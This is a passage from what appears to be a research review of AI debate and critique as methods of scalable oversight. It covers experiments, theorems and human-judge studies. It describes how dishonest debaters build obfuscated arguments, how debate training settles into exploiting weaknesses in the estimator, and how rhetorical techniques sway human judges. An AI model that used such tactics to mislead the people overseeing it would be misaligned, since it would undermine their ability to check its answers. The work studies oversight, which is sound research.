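$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if the choice is random. The same formula, applied in reverse, favours the critiques that lower the solver's score most, so the researchers can increase the pressure on the solver and the critic separately.

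The study used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong but sometimes got right, which deals with the problem of near-mastery. The questions came from programming contests, the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy without a critic but raised it with one, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. A rebuttal also helped on the puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

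Optimising the critic added almost nothing on average, since a solver selected against ordinary critiques was about as accurate as one selected against the most damaging critiques. A follow-up analysis posted under the results found that using several critiques per solution helped a great deal, mainly because averaging over them made the judge's score more reliable. Favouring the harshest critiques had little effect except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

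One of the published examples shows that a critique can lead the judge to the right verdict with a wrong calculation. A program used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program and both critics were wrong. The true value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

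The null result for critic optimisation seems to conflict with the Gemini experiment. In preliminary runs of that experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic didn't improve results unless it learned alongside the solver, and they concluded that training the two together was essential. Wu et al. (2026), in *RLAC*, also report that critics trained together with the generator work better than fixed ones, for factual text and code.

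The difference may arise because a solver in training can develop a new habit that a fixed critic always overlooks, and that habit may carry over to every other problem. Choosing among 50 existing solutions can't reproduce this. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't capture learning across questions, and its estimates are too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic. Its results are therefore better evidence for adding a critic than against training one.

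Training both sides doesn't guarantee useful arguments either. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. In theory the rules reward honesty, but in training the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

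### When only the final answer counts

The mathematics experiments have true labels only for the final answers, and the judge in the Gemini experiment rules only on whether the final answer is right. Kenton and colleagues point out that this removes part of debate's theoretical advantage. In theory, a critic narrows the dispute to one step, and the judge has to check only that step. But a solution with a false step can still reach the right answer, so a judge that has confirmed the error may still have to work out the correct answer and compare it with the solver's.

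In one of the published transcripts, the problem is to find the smallest whole number *n* such that *n*, its square root, its cube root and so on up to the eighth root are all different after rounding down. The solver assumed that the rounded roots would be consecutive numbers, found that this didn't yield a solution and answered 1024 anyway. The judge recognized that the argument had failed, but still had to decide whether 1024 was correct. It repeatedly miscalculated the eighth root and at one point treated 1024 as the known answer. It finally found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and rejected the solution.

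The judge could do this because 1024 fails a simple test. If the solver had guessed the correct answer, 4096, after the same broken argument, the judge would have had to rule out every smaller number before approving it, which amounts to solving the problem.

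## Long arguments with an error no one can locate

A critic can narrow a dispute to one step only if they know which step is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which the honest debater knew an argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated.

### Physics debates between people

The debates grew out of a project at OpenAI. According to *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, the project aimed to find ways for people to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. The questions were physics puzzles, for example about an iceberg, a circular train track or a ball on a string. These puzzles have definite answers but confuse most people who aren't experts. The judges were online workers. To qualify, they had to answer all five questions on a reasoning test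 correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they were attentive but still needed help.

At first, dishonest debaters used simpler tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the new rules made each side list its claims and focused each round on one disputed claim. Others used ambiguous words and chose the meaning later, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. The researchers also had to deal with overconfidence. If only the winner of a round counted, an honest debater who called a claim 98% likely would lose 98 times out of 100 to one who called it 99.99% likely. They therefore scored the probabilities themselves, which heavily penalizes the overconfident side in the rare cases when the claim is false.

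None of these rules stopped obfuscation. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater supports the answer with a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater supports that claim the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

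A small example from logic shows how an error can become hard to locate. Suppose a statement F is false. The debater picks a statement A with a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so one of them must be false. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so nobody who is unsure about A can say which claim is wrong. The debater can split both claims again using new uncertain statements, and exactly one of the four resulting claims will be false. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 claims, each with a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one.

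Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but they don't report how many debates they ran or how often the judges were wrong. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not tested this systematically. Their report is therefore good evidence that the problem arises between capable people, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens.

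### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

If the judge rejects every long argument whose author cannot show that each step is sound, the judge may also reject honest arguments, since they can be long too. The opponent's objection doesn't help the judge tell the two apart, because a dishonest opponent can claim that an honest argument contains a mistake they can't locate, just as an honest opponent would say of an obfuscated one.

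Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and cites a fast mathematical test that detects this without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this claim into two parts, that no factor lies below some number X and that no factor lies above it. The honest debater knows that the claim is false, but identifying the false half at every split would require factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a feasible time. The dishonest debater can also claim that the proof of the fast test has an error in some unknown place.

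In this case a judge might recognise the trick after learning that factoring is hard and that proofs of the test are well understood. The physics arguments had no such clue. The researchers also drew up honest arguments for two of the puzzles. With less than half of each argument written out, there were already about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

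One commenter suggested holding a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would settle the matter. An expert may be suspicious because problems approached this way usually turn messy, and a judge who hasn't worked through many such problems can't verify that.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but neither the debater nor the judge knows which step is false. If the judge checks one step at random, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the error. To find it with 95% probability, the judge has to check 95 of the 100 steps.

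Passing a few checks is also weak evidence that the argument is sound. If half of all such arguments are sound and half have one false step, a judge who checks 50 steps and finds nothing wrong should raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only 67%.

The judge's own mistakes make matters worse. Suppose the judge never misses a false step it checks but wrongly rejects 2% of true steps. With one random check per debate, sound arguments lose 2% of the time and flawed ones about 3%, so training would reward the two almost equally. Checking all 100 steps would always expose the flawed argument, but a sound one would survive only 13% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. This trade-off limits the useful length of the reviews studied by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which proves guarantees for a person who reviews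 a model's claim through small checks. The guarantees require knowing, for the task, how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

If the honest debater can find the false step, the judge needs to check only that step, almost regardless of the argument's length. This suggests that debate needs tasks where the answer has an argument that splits into steps the judge can check, and where the honest debater can find the false step in a bad argument. In the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues examined, the debater had often found the false step, but the judge failed to act on it. In the physics debates, a judge might have recognised the error if anyone had been able to point to it.

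### What the theory assumes about the debaters

The original theory of debate avoids the problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, Bob can always name the half of the range that Alice miscounted, because he can count both halves himself.

With such debaters, the judge needs to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little, using a measure they call debate query complexity: the number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. Suppose that a computation consists of *s* elementary logical operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs, so the number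 of bits is at most

$$\log_2 s + 3.$$

For a computation of about a million operations, this comes to 23 bits. They prove that for every question debate can settle efficiently, including those in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This is why, in theory, a limited judge can settle hard questions while leaving the search for the error to the debaters.

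*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced the all-powerful debaters with more realistic ones. "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater need only a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited power. Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check, so she can't hide an error behind a large claim. Bob reads the steps and names a false one, which the judge checks. In the 100-step example, Bob reads 100 steps and the judge reads one.

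This solution assumes that there is a complete argument which people can check and which is short enough for a model to write. Barnes and Christiano doubt that most expert knowledge can be put in this form. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write down steps that would convince a layperson, because the expert's concepts rest on long experience. Bob must also predict very accurately how a person would judge each step, since he decides where to object without asking anyone.

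Human judgement is often uncertain, which adds another condition. The doubly-efficient paper gives the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if roughly 75% of them find the flaw. Small errors in many such estimates can add up, so the proof requires that changing each estimate by up to some amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. If an argument has 100 steps and all are necessary, *K* can be as high as 100, while the square root is 10. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as published calls for some 20 million human judgements of the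 disputed step.

### An opponent who may be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces prover-estimator debate, which keeps the debate short and selective but no longer requires the honest opponent to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice gains or loses according to the size of Bob's error and whether she got its direction right.

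In the 100-step argument, Bob says that exactly one step is false and gives every step a 99% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know where the error is either, she can only pick a step at random and say that Bob's 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one where it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, she won whenever Bob failed to find the error, but now she has to show that his doubts are misplaced.

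But Bob can treat a sound argument in the same way. If all 100 steps are true and he still claims that one of them is false, he is off by only 0.01 on each. Alice is right, and her reward for it is tiny. For a true claim to earn a clear advantage, its argument has to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

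$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small ρ means that slight doubts about many subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. This definition is from the July 2026 version and corrects the original, which had led to an error in the main theorem.

Stability helps prevent true arguments from being rejected. Even without it, an honest estimator can defeat a false argument on average, so the drawback of using the protocol on an unsuitable task is that it rejects correct answers.

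### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain stability in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* using the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that 400 out of 600 papers support the claim and it is false, then at least 100 of those 400 papers don't support it, so checking one of the 400 at random exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single false report can change the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. The table compares these two cases with the 100-step argument, assuming each has just enough false parts to change the conclusion.

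| Argument | False parts needed | Chance that one random check finds one | ρ | Different checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all necessary | 1 | 1% | 100 | 95 |
| 50 of 99 papers in favour | 1 | 2% | 50 | 48 |
| 400 of 600 papers in favour | 100 | 25% | 4 | 11 |

The last argument has by far the most parts, but it is the easiest to check because its conclusion can be false only if many of its parts are false. Barnes and Christiano had reached much the same view in 2020, writing that if debaters can't find flaws in large arguments, one can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

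Li and colleagues turn this into a simpler protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. He doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true. If the debate goes through *d* levels of subclaims, his chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim had 99 subclaims, the full argument would contain 970,299 claims at the lowest level.

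They also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Changing the rules of the debate therefore won't eliminate the search for the error in an argument with 100 necessary steps. The proof doesn't cover a debater whose knowledge of the subject suggests where the error is, and this exception matters in practice.

By this measure, a mathematical proof is a poor candidate for prover-estimator debate, because one false step can ruin it, while a conclusion drawn from many independent studies is a good one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and using this kind of debate for the rest. Software falls in between. One bug can break a program, but its author can supply many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test matter less. Stability therefore depends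 partly on how the prover argues, and the prover needs to find only one stable argument for a true claim.

### Can models learn to debate this way?

These guarantees show that suitable strategies exist, but training still has to find them. The prover-estimator proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it constructs that estimator using the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and far too large to be practical for 100.

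Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, analyse debaters that must learn what convinces the judge from the verdicts alone. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can't learn to give correct answers, although cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. They also find cases in which debaters that would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge make a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge errs *k* times. In ordinary learning from labels, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. These are worst cases, which real tasks may not resemble.

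The one training experiment with prover-estimator debate failed before obfuscation could become an issue. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models, mostly with 1 billion parameters, on the QuALITY stories. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was usually negative or near zero. In a sample debate by a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the story. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say their results don't refute the theory. The models may also have been too weak for the task. The debates were short and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

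### What anyone has measured

Of these conditions, the judge's ability to check single steps has the most direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations used a language model as the checker, so they don't show how reliably people would check steps.

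The only evidence on debaters' ability to find the false step comes from the physics debates, which have no reported success rate. The critic-judge gap from the experiments on code and logic doesn't measure this ability, because a critic can score well by recognising that an answer is wrong, as the honest debater does with RSA-2048, without being able to say where the argument for it fails. The QuALITY debates don't test it either, since a few quotations often settle the question. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that on other questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge, in which case the debate would end in a stalemate.

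No one has tested stability this way. The values of ρ in the theory papers come from imagined collections of studies, where the rule for combining the evidence is known in advance. A research plan or a policy report has no such rule, so someone would have to decide how its conclusion depends on its parts before measuring ρ. The ability to find errors would be easier to measure. Researchers could give experts long arguments, tell them that the conclusions are false, and count how often they can name the false step.

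## Judges who already hold an opinion

A judge who can't check an argument has to rely on something else, often an existing opinion. This may be about the question itself, such as whether masks prevent infection, or about the AI, such as how often it is right. The debates about hidden stories avoided existing opinions about the question, since hardly anyone has views about an obscure science fiction story.

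### Trusting the chatbot

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer hard multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. Some were exam questions from MMLU. Others were QuALITY questions about stories, which the chatbot had in full but people did not have time to read within the five-minute limit.

| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
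|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The figures for people come from only four participants per task. The researchers left out a fifth participant from each task; these two had scored 84% and 89% unaided and so didn't need the chatbot. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which someone overseeing a real system would not see.

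The participants described cross-examining the chatbot, for example by asking about each option in a fresh conversation to check that its answers were consistent. If this explained their success, it would suggest that non-experts can get correct answers from an unreliable model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for much of the gain on MMLU. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

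The message counts are weak evidence, since people probably also send more messages about harder questions. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy would have been enough. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57.2% then implies that *k* is about 0.43. If the person accepts the chatbot's answer instead of guessing, and the chatbot is right on those questions with probability *m*, then

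$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,m.$$

With *m* at 0.572, the chatbot's accuracy when asked directly, this gives 75.6%, almost exactly what the participants achieved. The result is therefore possible without any cross-examination, but the match doesn't prove that the participants used this strategy. The chatbot may do worse on questions people don't know, and people could improve its answers by asking for its reasoning.

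The strategy also helps less as models improve. The person's advantage over the chatbot is *k*(1 − *m*), which is 18 percentage points here but would be 2 points if the chatbot were right 95% of the time.

On QuALITY, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy, and they doubt that the strategy would have helped people who couldn't finish the story. Participants reported asking the chatbot for quotations and searching the text for them, which let them check its answers against the story.

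### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language, and each had two possible answers. In the preliminary experiment, the model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could talk to it were right 69% of the time. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that reading both arguments did raise accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

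The main experiment gave 106 freelancers more time to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions. The researchers told them that the answers were right most of the time and had them research each one online for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the other scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every answer.

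Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. The list of questions gave limited help, because experts judged that only 39% of those about wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But some of the rise could be reasonable. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and a search exposes 30% of the wrong ones without ever casting doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should then raise the probability that the answer is right from 75% to 81%. Raising it much further is a mistake. One participant did so after finding nothing against a wrong answer, and wrote that it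 could have been rated 100% certain.

### Strong opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges' opinions about the subject rather than about the AI. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a series of factual claims as true or false, before and after hearing from GPT-4o in either a three-round debate, where the judge could question both sides, or an assigned consultancy. The models had reference sources to cite in both formats. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after each format, based on 448 sessions of each.

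| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. The groups also started with similar accuracy, so a judge's general outlook did little to predict whether they would be wrong about a particular claim. For example, someone who believes masks work can still be mistaken about how well a homemade one works.

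The groups differed more in consultancy. The published figures imply that mainstream judges ended up agreeing with 86% of the consultants who were right and 71% of those who were wrong. For sceptics, the rates were 82% and 53%. The sceptics may have done better with consultancy because they were more willing to distrust an AI adviser. This is only suggestive, because the study found no significant evidence that debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs (*p* = 0.13). Among sceptics alone, debate's final advantage of 4.7 percentage points was not significant either.

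The judge's initial confidence may matter more. Among judges whose initial confidence was below 40%, final accuracy was 20 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The difference was 10 points for moderate confidence and 7 for confidence above 70%.

Most of this advantage came from protecting answers that were already right. Depending on confidence, judges abandoned 12–20% of their correct answers after debate and 27–41% after consultancy. Debate was less effective at correcting firm mistakes. Judges who started out wrong and highly confident changed their answers 33% of the time after debate and 42% after consultancy, although this difference was not significant.

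### Weak opinions about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study led by Maria Victoria Carro, used topics on which most people have only vague opinions. The team wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as controlled nuclear fusion and quantum computers. The experiments included 507 people across five conditions, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments.

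Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft capable of supersonic flight. The researchers classed each participant as "grounded" or "erroneous" based on this answer. The participant then chose between a true and a false statement about a more specific question on the same topic, and rated their confidence. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, restricting an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. After reading a three-round debate or taking part in a consultancy, the participant answered the specific question again.

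The researchers aimed for equal numbers of grounded and erroneous judges, and randomly removed some responses where one group was too large. This mixture lets them count both the mistakes that debate corrects among judges who start out wrong and the correct answers that it overturns among judges who start out right.

| Judges | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
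| Debate, erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is significant (*p* = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. After consultancy, people were slightly less accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

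The groups were balanced on the general belief but not on the specific question, and the debate group happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve. With groups of this size, chance could explain the difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, and their results help show how much the low start mattered. After reading it, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Debate therefore seems to have helped, but by about 10 points rather than 16.

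Even so, people who read a debate did much worse than they could have by asking a good model. Without a debate, five commercial models answered the same specific questions correctly 85–93% of the time. Like the COVID-19 study, this experiment used assigned consultancy as its baseline. Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat open consultancy by a frontier model.

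### Model judges and their room to improve

Those models could gain much less from a debate than people could, because they answered most questions correctly before it. To allow for this, the last column of the table shows each judge's gain divided by its initial error rate, which is negative when the judge got worse. The models in the table were not instructed to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* | Change as a share of initial errors |
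|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 | +28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 | +37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 | +43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 | −6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 | −11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 | −43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 | −90% |

By this measure, GPT-5.2 benefited at least as much as people did. Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy and got worse, though the decline was not quite statistically significant. So room to improve can limit a gain, but we can't predict from it whether debate will help or hurt.

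Carro and colleagues suggest the same two limits as Kenton and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater in capability, and the small open models may have been too weak to assess the arguments. They call this explanation tentative, and the human judges don't fit it well, since they presumably had the largest capability gap and still benefited. The experiment also can't test Elasky and colleagues' proposed rule that a critic must outperform the judge, because it didn't measure how well Claude Opus 4.5 classified the statements itself.

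The team also tried to give models opinions by prompting them to hold a grounded or an erroneous belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). Under a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But the team told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. The results may therefore reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions more than how a model changes its mind.

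Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar technique. They gave GPT-4o personas based on the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With a persona, it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debate, compared with 69.8% without one and 70.1% for people. The 78.5% figure comes from debates in which the debaters knew the judge's persona, but accuracy was still 77.3% when they didn't. It is unclear why a persona should help. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so there was no general capability gap between them and the AI judge.

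### Panels of judges

If judges' opinions distort their verdicts, combining several verdicts might cancel some of the errors. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

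Most of the benefit is what arithmetic would predict. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For *p* = 0.586, people's combined accuracy after reading a debate, this formula gives 62.8%, very close to the observed 62.5%. By the same formula, voting lowers accuracy when *p* is below one half. Panels with a majority of mistaken judges improved from 19.4% to 41.7% after the debate, but were still wrong more often than right. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges share, so it can't replace a method that gets individual judges above 50%.

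Discussion didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked after reading the debate. Among models, discussion could lower accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies that didn't need to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time.

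Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Their minority judges gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these panels also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

### Detective stories with a known culprit

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) found that the way debaters argue can influence a verdict even when the facts stay the same. The researchers created 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one of the models used a rhetorical technique designed to exploit a bias in human judgement, and which model did so varied.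 After exclusions, the sample was 369 people, who each read one debate without seeing the story.

The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This estimate probably overstates the effect of typical rhetoric, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

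Judges' accuracy works out to about 51.5% in the manipulated debates and 51.4% in the others, barely above chance. The manipulation barely changed overall accuracy because it moved judges toward the correct answer about as often as away from it. Accuracy would have been roughly 43% if only the side accusing the innocent suspect had used it. Confidence didn't predict accuracy either, and even the most confident judges were right less than half of the time. In the science debates, however, judges with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time.

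### Why the two October studies differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Their final accuracies, 57.6% from 92 people and 51.5% from 369, are not significantly different. Carro's team measured whether people improved on their initial answers, while Liu and colleagues measured whether rhetoric could change a verdict, so debate could improve on people's initial opinions and still be open to manipulation.

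People who know nothing about a story should be right half the time by guessing, and even the unmanipulated detective debates gave them almost no help. Manipulation therefore can't be the main reason for the low accuracy.

The choice of task probably contributed. For each story, the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious, and the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. With only four stories, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The science experiment had 100 questions, so a few misleading ones mattered less.

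Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and that side spoke first in the two stories judges found easiest, so the difference may have little to do with order.

The debaters also had different material to argue from. The detective debaters could use only facts from the story, so the side accusing an innocent person could build its case entirely from true statements. In the science debates, the dishonest side often had to deny something well documented. In a sample debate about supersonic flight, the dishonest debater argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The honest debater named Concorde and gave the year it entered commercial service, and a judge who couldn't check the date might still have heard of the plane.

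Results from one of the detective stories suggest that judges do better when they find the decisive evidence. In a case about a stolen necklace, the thief's heels had left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect wore a coat with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 chose the right suspect. Only 4 of the other 16 did, and many of those 16 reasoned that the pockets gave the innocent man an opportunity.

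Differences between the two groups of judges are a less likely explanation, since both teams recruited English speakers through the same website. But judges of the science debates already had opinions and some general knowledge, while judges of the detective debates knew only what the debaters told them. An existing opinion can make a judge resist a good argument, but the knowledge behind it can also help the judge recognise a bad one.

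## Critique models for summaries and code

In the necklace case, most judges who relied on the physical evidence chose the right suspect. Researchers train critics to point judges to that kind of evidence. A critic often quotes the passage it criticizes beside its comment, so the judge only has to decide whether that flaw is real, which is usually easier than judging the whole answer. Judges can also reject bad comments, so a critic can be useful even if many of its comments are wrong.

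In the older training method, people write critiques of real answers and the model learns to imitate them. The newer method applies RLHF to critiques. The model writes several critiques of each answer, and people rate them. Elasky and colleagues prompted their critics without training them to critique, and a single critique still gave most of the benefit of a full debate.

### More flaws in summaries

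*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) used the older method with models similar to GPT-3. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. One summary set a story about a quiet king in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. The same model learned to write summaries, recognise flawed ones and criticise them, so the critic had no knowledge that the writer lacked.

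In the main experiment, raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. They found about 50% more flaws with critiques. For the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw in 78% with critiques and 54% without them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when they had critiques. In an earlier trial, raters took about 6.3 minutes per summary with or without eight critiques.

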